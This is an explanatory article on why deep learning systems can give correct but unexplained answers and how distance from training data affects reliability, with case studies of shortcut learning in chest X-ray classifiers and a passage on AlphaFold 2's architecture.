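# Correct answers without explanations: why deep learning systems can be right for unknown reasons, and how closeness to the training data affects their reliability

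## Accuracy, explanation and the training distribution

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which engineers fit very large mathematical functions, called neural networks, to examples of a task instead of writing out the steps by hand. Most current systems for recognising images, generating text and predicting the shapes of proteins use it, and weather forecasting increasingly does too. These systems often give correct answers that nobody can explain, including the people who built them. They also tend to make more mistakes the less their inputs resemble their training examples.

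Whether anyone can explain a deep learning system's answer is a separate question from whether the answer deserves trust on a given input, though discussions of whether to rely on such systems often confuse the two. A procedure can be right every time without anyone understanding it, and understanding a procedure doesn't make it a good one.

### Fitting a network to examples

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an X-ray, and returns one or more numbers, such as the probability of pneumonia. Layers of simple units compute the output from the input. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the results, adds a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

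Training starts from random weights. The program runs a batch of examples with known answers through the network, and a loss function turns the gap between the network's outputs and the right ones into a single number. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would lower that number, and the program moves each weight a little that way:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

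Training adjusts the network's weights many thousands or millions of times. Each adjustment uses only the current weights, a step size and a slope calculated from the actual and desired outputs. Training doesn't use reasons of the kind a radiologist could write in a report, and it runs the same way whether or not such reasons exist.

We cannot tell from a low loss how a network gets its answers, because two networks with quite different internal procedures have the same loss if their outputs agree on the examples. Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, describes several networks that detected Alzheimer's disease in brain scans equally well. Visualisations of what they relied on differed, even when only the random starting weights changed between training runs.

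A network can fit its training examples in ways that do not carry over to new data. It may rely on a shortcut, meaning a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but not in general. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. A sand detector would do as well as a camel detector on those pictures. A network may also memorise, reproducing training examples or close variants instead of applying a rule that covers new ones. *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) describes an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues shuffled the labels of an image collection so that they no longer matched the pictures. The network still reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images but was useless on new ones. With the correct labels, the same network also reached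 nearly 100% on the training images and labelled new images correctly as well, so training accuracy alone could not distinguish the two cases.

### What a test guarantees

Engineers therefore keep some examples out of training and use them to estimate accuracy. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, treats this split as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. It guarantees something about the accuracy estimate, and a short calculation shows how strong that guarantee is.

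Once training ends, the weights stay put and the network is a fixed function. It has some true error rate e, the share of wrong answers it would give over all the inputs that the source of the examples could supply. If the engineers draw n fresh cases independently from that source, each case is like the toss of a coin that lands on "wrong" with probability e. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result of probability theory, limits how far the observed error rate ê can stray from the true one:

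P(|ê − e| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for t, which gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n). With n = 10,000 that is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. A network that gets 300 of 10,000 test cases wrong has an observed error rate of 3%, and its true rate very probably lies between 1.6% and 4.4%. (Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.)

The formula does not include the number of weights or anything about how the network works. The same margin would hold for a table of stored answers or a panel of doctors. Establishing a system's accuracy therefore does not require any explanation of how it produces its answers.

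The guarantee holds only if the test cases play no part in choosing the network. This rules out the training data, because training adjusts the weights to do well on those cases. Strictly speaking, it also rules out a test set that a team has used repeatedly to decide which version to keep. In practice, such reuse has done less harm than theorists feared. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reviews evidence that models that scored better on an old test set also scored better on a newly collected one.

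A more demanding condition is that inputs come from the training distribution, the pattern of inputs and their relative frequencies from which the training examples were drawn. *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, sets out the usual assumption that training and test cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. If later inputs come from a different distribution, we can conclude nothing about them without strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related. An input is in-distribution if it could have come from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution if it could not have or was very unlikely to. A distribution shift is any difference between the inputs in training and those in use.

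A distribution shift can lower a network's accuracy even when it introduces no new kinds of cases. Suppose a network is right on every common kind of case and wrong on every case of one rare kind, which makes up 1% of the data from one hospital. Its held-out accuracy is 99%. At a second hospital, where the rare kind makes up 30% of patients, its accuracy is 70%, although the network has not changed and every patient resembles somebody in the training set. The 99% was an average over the first hospital's mix of cases. Even there, nobody could tell from that figure whether the answer for a given patient was right.

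Other measures of performance have the same limitation. Medical studies often report the AUC, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Many networks also return a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. If the network is well calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels, this score can provide information about an individual case that accuracy doesn't. But researchers check calibration on held-out data too, so good calibration, like high accuracy, may not carry over to other inputs.

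### What an explanation would be about

Suppose a network correctly marks a bone in a CT scan as the L1 vertebra, the topmost vertebra of the lower back. Explaining the computation means describing how the network got from the scan to that bone. Explaining the phenomenon means describing why the bone is L1, whatever the network did. It is L1 because it lies directly below T12, the lowest vertebra with ribs attached. Radiologists find L1 by scanning down for the last ribs, so for them the two explanations are nearly the same. Elton, whose group trained networks on this task, found the networks brittle and took this as a sign that they worked differently. He guesses that they did something like pick out the bright object just above the kidneys.

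Elton divides accounts of a network into three kinds and does not use the term "explanation of the phenomenon". The first kind reproduces much of the network's input-output behaviour in words people can follow, without any claim about what happens inside. Mechanistic explanations describe, approximately but faithfully, how the network actually transforms the data, and these are explanations of the computation. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to recover them from trained networks. Meta-level explanations refer to the data, architecture, learning rule and objective that produced the network. Elton compares them to explaining an animal's behaviour by evolution and conditioning.

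For robustness, Elton trusts only mechanistic explanations, and he has evidence for doubting input-output ones. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the answer, barely change when researchers randomise many of a network's layers, so people can't learn much about the network from them.

A meta-level explanation is always available. Hasson and colleagues emphasize that engineers chose the architecture and the learning rule and can read every weight, so they consider a neural network a "glass box" that looks black only to people who insist on finding simple rules in it. Both papers quote Richard Feynman's line "What I cannot create, I do not understand". Taken literally, it means that we must be able to create something to understand it, but Elton's use of it depends on the converse, that whoever can create something understands it. Meta-level explanations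 are also of limited practical use, because "It learned from these scans with this objective" is equally true of the network's right and wrong answers. They can show which inputs the training data covered, but that helps only if coverage is related to reliability.

### Fitting x² with straight lines

A very small model shows how coverage and explanation could be connected. It approximates the curve y = x² between −1 and 1 with 20 straight segments, which join points on the curve spaced 0.1 apart in x. The model is a list of these segments, each stored as a slope and a constant. Given a value of x, it finds the segment that covers x and calculates the height of the line there.

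The model is very accurate for inputs between −1 and 1. Between two marked points, the segment lies slightly above the curve. The gap is widest at the midpoint, where it equals the square of the segment's width times the curve's second derivative, divided by 8. Here that is 0.1² × 2 / 8 = 0.0025. If an answer counts as right when it is within 0.01 of the truth, the model will pass any held-out test with inputs in this range, however large the test is.

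No segment covers x = 3. If the model extends its last segment, which runs from (0.9, 0.81) to (1, 1) along y = 1.9x − 0.9, it predicts 4.8. The true value is 9.

| x | Model | True value | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| 1.1 | 1.19 | 1.21 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 1.95 | 2.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 9 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 18.1 | 100 | 81.9 |

In every row, the true value minus the model's answer is (x − 0.9)(x − 1). This difference is tiny when x is between the two marked points and grows roughly as the square of the distance beyond them. By the 0.01 standard, the model is wrong everywhere beyond about 1.06. It can only interpolate (answer between known examples), not extrapolate (answer beyond their range).

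The list of segments doesn't contain the instruction "square it". A person reading down the slopes would notice that they rise from −1.9 to 1.9 in steps of 0.2, and might work out the rule from that, but the model doesn't use this pattern. The list fully explains the computation, and anyone can follow it in a minute and see that x = 3 is a problem. But the model contains no explanation of the phenomenon, that is, of why these heights go with these positions.

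Real ReLU networks also compute functions made of straight pieces (flat pieces when there are several inputs), but training determines where the bends fall. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks of this kind on x² between −3 and 3. Increasing the number of training points from 5 to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly helped the network put its bends in better places. Past x = 3, the output of such a network continues in a straight line with a slope of about 6, which would give 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36.

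Xu and colleagues established the pattern more generally. They proved that the output of a two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line along any direction away from the origin, under the idealised assumptions of infinite width and infinitely small training steps. They then fitted straight lines to the outputs of ordinary trained networks outside the training range, and the lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The outputs became nearly straight almost as soon as the inputs left the range of the training data.

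Other designs fail differently. Rocha and colleagues found that a network of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off at both ends, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. They also discuss a finding by Kang and colleagues that networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, tend to drift towards one constant answer as the inputs become less like the training data. That answer is roughly the best single guess for the training data as a whole. This failure may be more dangerous, because a middling answer arouses less suspicion than an absurd one.

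### The direct-fit hypothesis

Elton claims, as do Hasson and colleagues, that large networks generally work much like the list of segments. Hasson and colleagues, neuroscientists writing mainly about the brain, call this "direct fit". On their account, a network with millions of weights and densely sampled data places each new input among past examples and computes an answer from the nearby ones, without discovering the process that generates the data. It generalises only within its interpolation zone, the region that the examples span.

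Their demonstration used a network with three hidden layers of 300 units and about 180,600 weights. They trained it on 10,000 points from a sine wave between −5 and 5 and tested it from −15 to 15. Its predictions lay on the curve inside the training range but had no useful relation to it outside, even though a sine wave repeats and a single parameter was enough to describe this one. They then kept the sine wave in the middle, put an arbitrary random walk on either side of it, and trained the same network on 30,000 points from the whole range. This time it predicted new points accurately throughout, whereas a model that had learned that the curve was a sine wave would have failed badly on the outer parts.

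This second result is why Hasson and colleagues regard direct fit as a strength. Much of the world can't be described by a short formula, and with enough data the interpolation zone can grow until it covers almost every new input. Their example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network trained on 200 million images of 8 million people, which also worked on people who were not in the training set. They argue that the same network, trained only on Western faces, would do poorly on East Asian ones.

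Elton draws the gloomier conclusion, and he argues for it from a different starting point. As engineers enlarge a network, its error on held-out data first falls, then rises, then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Large modern networks sit in the final stretch, where they pass through every training point and still do well on new ones. Elton takes this to mean that they interpolate smoothly between neighbouring points and extract no high-level rules. If so, a faithful account of the computation would have to describe a vast patchwork fitted to a vast data set, and the closer it came to being accurate the less use it would be to a human reader. And a patchwork has nothing to go on where there are no patches. Being hard to explain and being unreliable outside the data would then have one cause. (His remedy is a "warning light" that comes on when an input lies outside the training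 distribution.)

The argument's step from double descent to local interpolation is weak. Double descent describes error rates, and a network that had found the true rule would also fit every clean training point and do well on held-out data. One therefore cannot tell from the error curve whether a network has found the rule or is interpolating locally. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, warn against confusing two senses of "interpolation": having zero error on the training data, and answering queries that lie between training examples.

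A new input lies between the training points, in one sense, if it falls inside their convex hull, the smallest region without dents that encloses them all. In data with more than about 100 dimensions this almost never happens, so by that standard successful networks extrapolate nearly all the time. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that this does not hold in a network's representation space, the internal coordinates in which it places inputs, with those it treats alike close together. In the last hidden layer, most test inputs do fall inside the hull, although closeness to the training data tracks accuracy better than the hull does. The hypothesis that networks are reliable between their training points probably survives, but only if "between the training points" is replaced with "near the training data",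 and it is hard to decide how to measure nearness.

Elton's statement that networks have "no hope of extrapolating" is too strong. Xu and colleagues proved that ReLU networks can learn a linear rule and apply it at any distance from the training data, if those data extend in every direction. Rocha and colleagues point to the function |x|, which consists of two straight pieces meeting at zero. A ReLU network trained on a range that includes the corner continues the function beyond that range with almost no error, because the network is itself made of straight pieces. Xu and colleagues also report that graph neural networks, which work on nodes and links, can solve shortest-path problems on graphs larger than any in training, once a designer has built the right non-linear step into the architecture. Architecture strongly affected extrapolation in these experiments, although Elton's claim that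 its details hardly matter may be roughly true within the training data. The networks succeeded where their form matched the rule, by chance or by design, but nobody designing a classifier for chest X-rays knows what rule to match.

Direct fit is therefore a hypothesis, and the evidence offered for it in 2020 came largely from curves with one input and from reinterpreting networks that other people had built. The hypothesis predicts that accuracy will fall as inputs leave the region that training covered densely, and that researchers who examine a network's internal workings will find a patchwork rather than a compact rule. Either prediction could fail while the other holds. Researchers can check at least one of them in medical classifiers, protein and weather models, language models, and networks trained on problems with known laws, using inputs far more complex than those of one-input curves.

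## Chest X-ray classifiers: race, pneumonia and COVID-19

Several hospitals have released collections of more than 100,000 chest X-rays, so researchers can train a network on one hospital's patients and test it on another's. Medical papers call a test internal if it uses held-out data from the hospitals that supplied the training images, and external if the images come from elsewhere. Networks trained to recognise a patient's race did almost as well on external tests as on internal ones, and nobody has fully explained how they do it. Networks trained to detect pneumonia and COVID-19 often did worse on external tests. Researchers identified some of what those networks relied on, and much of it was unrelated to disease.

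### Recognising race

Radiologists generally believe that an X-ray doesn't show a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays. They treat race as a social category rather than a biological one, which makes it more surprising that a chest X-ray reveals it. Their chest X-rays came from MIMIC-CXR (53,073 patients), CheXpert (65,400) and an Emory University collection (90,518). They studied Asian, Black and White patients and left out groups that were too small or that the collections recorded inconsistently.

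The AUCs for picking out Black patients were:

| Trained on | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on Emory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.982 | 0.962 | 0.983 |
| CheXpert | 0.955 | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| Emory | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.992 |

The network trained on MIMIC-CXR did as well at Emory as on its own held-out data. For Asian and White patients, the external AUCs ranged from 0.914 to 0.975. The method also worked on other kinds of image, though less well. On chest CT scans, the AUC was 0.96 on internal data and 0.87 and 0.90 on two external datasets. On mammograms, it was 0.81.

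The team then looked for the cue. They could test a candidate by trying to predict race from it alone, or by removing it (or holding it constant) and checking whether the network still succeeded.

| Candidate cue | AUC from the cue alone | AUC of the network without help from the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 | 0.92–0.99 within groups of similar index |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 | 0.91–0.95 on X-rays with no finding |
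| Bone density | 0.50 from average tissue brightness | 0.945–0.960 with the brightest pixels clipped |
| Breast density (mammograms) | 0.54, or 0.61 with age added | – |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.64–0.65 | – |

The bone test is less conclusive than it looks, because the team could not check whether some bone remained visible after clipping. A network trained on MIMIC-CXR data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75, so disease may be a contributor. Balancing the diseases may also have meant training on fewer images, which could account for some of the drop.

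Damaging the images didn't isolate the cue either. A low-pass filter keeps an image's coarse patches of light and dark, while a high-pass filter keeps fine detail such as edges and texture. Networks could recognise race from either. With strong high-pass filtering, the radiologists on the team couldn't tell that they were looking at an X-ray, but the network still performed well. At a resolution of 160 × 160 pixels the AUC stayed above 0.95, and even at 4 × 4 the network did better than chance. Noise and blur did more harm, cutting the AUC to 0.74–0.80 and 0.64–0.72 respectively. When the team divided the images into a 3 × 3 grid, the network in most cases did nearly as well with a single square as with the whole image.

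Gichoya and colleagues state in their abstract that race detection is not due to proxies or imaging-related variables. In their discussion, they are more careful and allow that a combination of such features could be partly responsible. Their experiments support the more careful claim, because an AUC of 0.65 from a handful of recorded variables shows that those variables are not enough to explain race detection, but doesn't rule out unrecorded ones.

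### Later attempts to find the cue

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether the information about race lies in the shades of grey rather than the anatomy. A histogram counts how many pixels have each shade, but not where they are. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), they found that race can be identified from these histograms alone. This is compatible with the earlier study, in which average brightness failed to identify race, because an average reduces the whole histogram to one number. The result might also help explain why a ninth of the picture was nearly enough to identify race.

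But a histogram depends on the machine, the exposure and the processing software as well as on the patient's body. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) attributes part of the effect to how hospitals take the images, and reports that correcting for this reduces underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of classifiers to miss disease more often in some groups. The 2026 preprocessing paper also lists view position, the direction in which the X-rays pass through the chest, among the major contributors. In a standard view they pass from back to front, but portable machines, used for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, usually send them from front to back.

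View position is also related to illness. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* examined 112,104 X-rays and found that front-to-back views had more than three times the odds of being labeled "consolidation", meaning that something has filled the air spaces of the lung. If a hospital also uses portable machines more often for one racial group than another, view position could help a network predict both race and disease.

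Gichoya and colleagues had argued against explanations of this kind because, they said, the hospital imaged all patients in the same places and by the same processes in two of their collections. That claim seems too strong for MIMIC-CXR. According to *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, 60.5% of its frontal images are portable front-to-back views, so the rest were taken differently.

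*RadDiff* (2026) presents a system that compares two sets of X-rays and describes the differences in words. Its developers trained a network to predict race from 15,000 X-rays, a third each from White, Asian and Black patients. They then compared the White and Asian images that the network had classified with more than 95% confidence. The two sets differed markedly in several ways, including how often the images looked normal, and the developers concluded that non-biological factors largely drive race prediction. This is plausible, but the comparison alone doesn't show it, because the network may not use any of the differences found. To show that the network uses a feature, somebody has to change that feature and see whether the output changes.

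Heart ultrasound gave a different result. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex from ultrasound videos, including videos from other institutions, but their race predictions were less accurate and did not generalize well to other institutions. The study attributes their limited success with race to known characteristics that differ between racial groups in large populations. Chest X-rays may contain more of these cues, or more stable ones. Acquisition settings probably explain part of the chest X-ray result, but how much is unsettled.

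It is also unclear whether or how diagnostic networks use this information. The preprocessing paper cites work by Glocker and colleagues, who allowed for several confounding factors and found small but statistically significant differences between racial groups in the representation space of diagnostic networks. These differences show that the information is present, but they don't establish that the networks use it to diagnose disease.

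### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

A shortcut is easier to study when researchers can control how well it predicts the answer. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, did this with 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient network in Indiana. Based on labels taken from radiologists' written reports, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

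| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In the bottom row, the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their pooled test data, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. The pooled score was higher because the network could benefit from detecting which hospital an image came from.

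A rule that ignores the lungs completely and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image shows how much there was to gain. The test sets contained 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 22,062 NIH images. At the pneumonia rates above, about 92% of the pneumonia cases come from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the images without pneumonia come from NIH. Now draw one image of each kind at random, as the AUC requires. In about 73% of such pairs, the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other image is from NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. In about 25%, both come from the same hospital and the rule can only toss a coin. The expected AUC is therefore

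0.73 + 0.25 / 2 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues ran this rule and obtained 0.861, which is better than any of their networks managed within a single hospital.

A network can easily identify which hospital a chest X-ray came from. One trained to do this was correct for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Technicians put a small metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and hospitals use different tokens, but the network did not need the token. When researchers divided NIH images into 49 blocks, about 36 of them, on average, were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

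To test whether networks would exploit this, the team built training sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital, with 5% pneumonia overall, and varied each hospital's share of the cases to change how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. When pneumonia rates were equal at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641.

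A network that relies on a shortcut can also learn something useful. In the natural data, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana as well, perhaps because it had more training examples. The Indiana figures are imprecise, though, because that collection contained only 39 pneumonia cases.

Training and testing at one hospital doesn't remove the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they reviewed the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so here too the type of machine helped predict the diagnosis.

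### COVID-19 and what the heat maps showed

In 2020, many groups built COVID-19 training data by taking positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt networks trained on such data and tested them on X-rays from new hospitals.

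DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset combined 112,120 NIH images, all negative for COVID-19, with 408 images collected mostly from figures in scientific papers. Their second dataset came from the Valencia region of Spain, with 96,270 negative images from one hospital and 1,596 positive images from several. Networks trained on the first dataset had an internal AUC of 0.992, which fell to 0.76 when they were tested on the second. For networks trained on the second dataset and tested on the first, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so the first networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing.

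They had expected the Spanish data to be safer because both halves came from one region, but 58.1% of the positive images were front-to-back views, against 4.7% of the negative ones. They also considered whether the labels caused the gap, since some Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but no visible signs on the X-ray. Most of the gap remained when they counted only cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 (0.973 internally, 0.74 externally), and simpler networks didn't close it either.

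To find out what the networks were using, the team made heat maps, also called saliency maps, by a method called Expected Gradients. It gives every pixel i of an image x a score:

φᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the slope taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

Here f is the network's output and x′ is a reference image, in this case a COVID-negative image from the training data. The program blends the reference with the image under study in some proportion α between 0 and 1. It then calculates how fast the output for the blended image changes as pixel i gets brighter, and multiplies this rate by the difference in pixel i's brightness between the two images. The pixel's score is the average of these results over many references and proportions. The scores of all the pixels add up to the difference between the network's output for the image under study and its average output for the references,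 and the heat map shows how that difference is divided among the pixels.

Some heat maps highlighted the lungs, but many also highlighted the left-right markers, arrows that journal authors had drawn on the images, the image edges and the outline of the heart. The team then edited images to test the effect of the markers and the position of the shoulders. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's estimate for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to about one in two. The estimate for the positive patient fell but stayed firmly positive. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving another negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the estimate, but not enough to change the answer. These edits show that the markers and shoulders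 affected the output in those images, but they involved too few images to show how often either cue decided a diagnosis.

The team also trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network edits images and another tries to tell the edited images from real ones, to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and vice versa. The edits changed the markers and the image borders, but also made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. So the data contained real signs of COVID-19, along with shortcuts that were at least as useful.

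### Where the score lies and why the answer is right

*Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, a review from October 2025, is too generous in describing systems that highlight lesions as having excellent interpretability, as the COVID-19 study helps to show. A heat map indicates where changes in brightness affect the output, but not which property of those pixels matters or whether that property goes with the disease at any other hospital. The map would mark the same cloudy patch of lung whether the network was responding to fluid or to the contrast setting of a machine that one hospital uses for its sickest patients.

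Contrast and sharpness affect every part of an image, including the lungs. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether they could serve as shortcuts by using "detectives", networks that can use only one cue. If such a network can separate positive from negative images, the cue is available as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were each enough to predict the diagnosis in COVIDx, a widely used public collection assembled by computer scientists. Three collections curated by medical professionals passed the same test. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes work by Bassi and Attux in which the heat maps matched the areas that radiologists considered important, yet internal and external results still differed because of bias in the data.

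Heat maps failed in a different way for race, because they marked no region consistently. Covering the regions they did mark lowered the AUC, but it stayed at 0.67 or above. A heat map shows only locations, so it helps little when the information is nearly everywhere in the image. Elton doubts that such maps are faithful to the network, but even a perfectly faithful map would have these limits.

Heat maps are still useful for spotting possible shortcuts. If a map highlights a marker in the corner of an X-ray, that is a good reason to swap the marker and check whether the prediction changes. Heat maps can sometimes also expose shortcuts that people can't see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes earlier work by the same group on brain scans, which compared heat maps for Alzheimer's disease with heat maps for sex and race. The group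 inferred from the similarity between the maps that the disease classifier was using demographic cues, but could not name the visual features involved.

### Does unexplained mean unreliable?

The race and COVID-19 networks can be used to test the idea that people shouldn't rely on answers nobody can explain. Both studies used DenseNet-121, among other network designs, and both produced networks that did extremely well on held-out data before anyone had an explanation. At new hospitals, the race networks scored between 0.91 and 0.98, while the COVID-19 networks scored between 0.70 and 0.76. Nobody could have predicted which would fail from the lack of an explanation, because it was common to both. External testing revealed the COVID-19 networks' failure before the team had interpreted any heat maps.

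A large difference between hospitals doesn't guarantee failure either. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the view position, and these stayed accurate when moved between the same two datasets where the COVID-19 networks had failed. The images differed just as much, but the cues for sex and view position were still reliable, whereas the style of a left-right marker no longer indicated COVID-19. This complicates the direct-fit hypothesis, because a new image's distance from the training data matters less if the differences are irrelevant to the task.

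The same result suggests that a network can do well on an external test by using a shortcut. If men and women have different rates of COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network that recognises sex will do better than chance at both without detecting any disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of their networks' performance. This is reasonable, although they did not measure how much of the remaining external accuracy came from shortcuts. Zech and colleagues give a clearer example. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. A network that detects tubes could do well at every hospital and still miss emergency patients whose collapsed lungs have not yet been treated.

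An explanation gives some ability to predict failures. Once the COVID-19 team knew about the markers, they could move one and shift a confident negative prediction to even odds. Nobody can yet do the same for the race networks, and good results on three hospital collections don't show where the networks might fail on a fourth. One hint is that performance dropped on photographs of X-rays, though it stayed above chance. Another is that an earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues reached an AUC of only 0.66 for race on 1,296 X-rays from another institution. Gichoya and colleagues suspect the training method was responsible for that result but couldn't obtain the data to check.

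### More recent tests at new sites

Newer studies still find that classifiers perform worse at new sites, but not in every comparison. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* (2025) compared a classifier's results on MIMIC-CXR and on X-rays from the US Veterans Health Administration. In the comparison by age group, the AUC fell by 0.15 to 0.2 for the two worst-affected labels, an enlarged middle of the chest and medical devices. The comparison by view position showed no statistically significant differences between the collections. A single AUC for the new site would not show how the loss varies between labels.

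A classifier's performance can also drop over time within one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of patients from the same institution. The AUC was 0.76 on the first set, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which ran until January 2022.

Researchers disagree about how much local training helps. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, advises hospitals to train models on their own data whenever they have enough. This removes differences between hospitals, but the reversed images at Mount Sinai show that it can leave differences between departments. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) states that more data does not reliably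 solve the problem and recommends checking collections for likely shortcuts before training. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek suggest that every hospital contributing images should supply both positive and negative cases. A hospital's markers and machines would then no longer reveal the answer by themselves, although they could still provide a clue wherever disease rates differ.

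## AlphaFold: accurate protein structures without an account of folding

Every two years, researchers who predict the shapes of proteins take a blind test called CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction). The organisers hand out proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, so no entrant can have trained on the answers. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a deep learning system from the company DeepMind, beat every other entry by a wide margin. It predicts a protein's shape without explaining why the protein has that shape. Researchers still disagree about whether the network has learned some of the physics behind protein shapes or mostly reproduces structures from its training data.

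### From related sequences to a structure

A protein is a chain of linked amino acids, called residues. The chain usually folds into a compact shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in the laboratory takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that around 100,000 unique proteins had known structures, compared with billions of known protein sequences. AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's sequence and predicts the positions of its atoms.

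In principle, physics should be enough to calculate protein structures, but simulating the forces on every atom takes too much computation for most proteins. According to *Starting at Go*, researchers had begun turning to statistics by around 2010. The main statistical clue comes from evolution. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one can leave a gap or a clash that a mutation in the other repairs, so over a long time the two positions tend to change together.

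To find such pairs, a program searches databases for related proteins and arranges their sequences in a multiple sequence alignment, a table with one row per protein and one column per position. Suppose half of the rows have a positively charged residue in column 12, and half have a negatively charged one in column 80. If the columns varied independently, about a quarter of the rows would have both. If half of the rows have both, the two residues may well be next to each other in the folded protein, however far apart they are along the chain. *Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation* used couplings of this kind in 2011 to calculate reasonably accurate structures for 15 proteins, each in under an hour on a laptop.

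AlphaFold 2 starts from the same alignment, plus the structures of a few related proteins if any are available. It works on two tables at once: the alignment itself, and a table with an entry for every pair of residues. The tables pass through 48 blocks of a network called the Evoformer. In each block, patterns in the alignment update the pair table, and the pair table in turn affects how the network processes the alignment. The blocks also update the pairs in triangles, because the distances have to fit together in space. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 apart. (An ångström, written Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre.)

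A second network, the structure module, turns the tables into coordinates. It treats the residues as free-floating rigid bodies, places them all at the same point, and then shifts and rotates them step by step. The chain may break during these steps, which lets every part of the structure adjust at the same time. The result then goes back through the whole network for further refinement, a process Jumper and colleagues call recycling.

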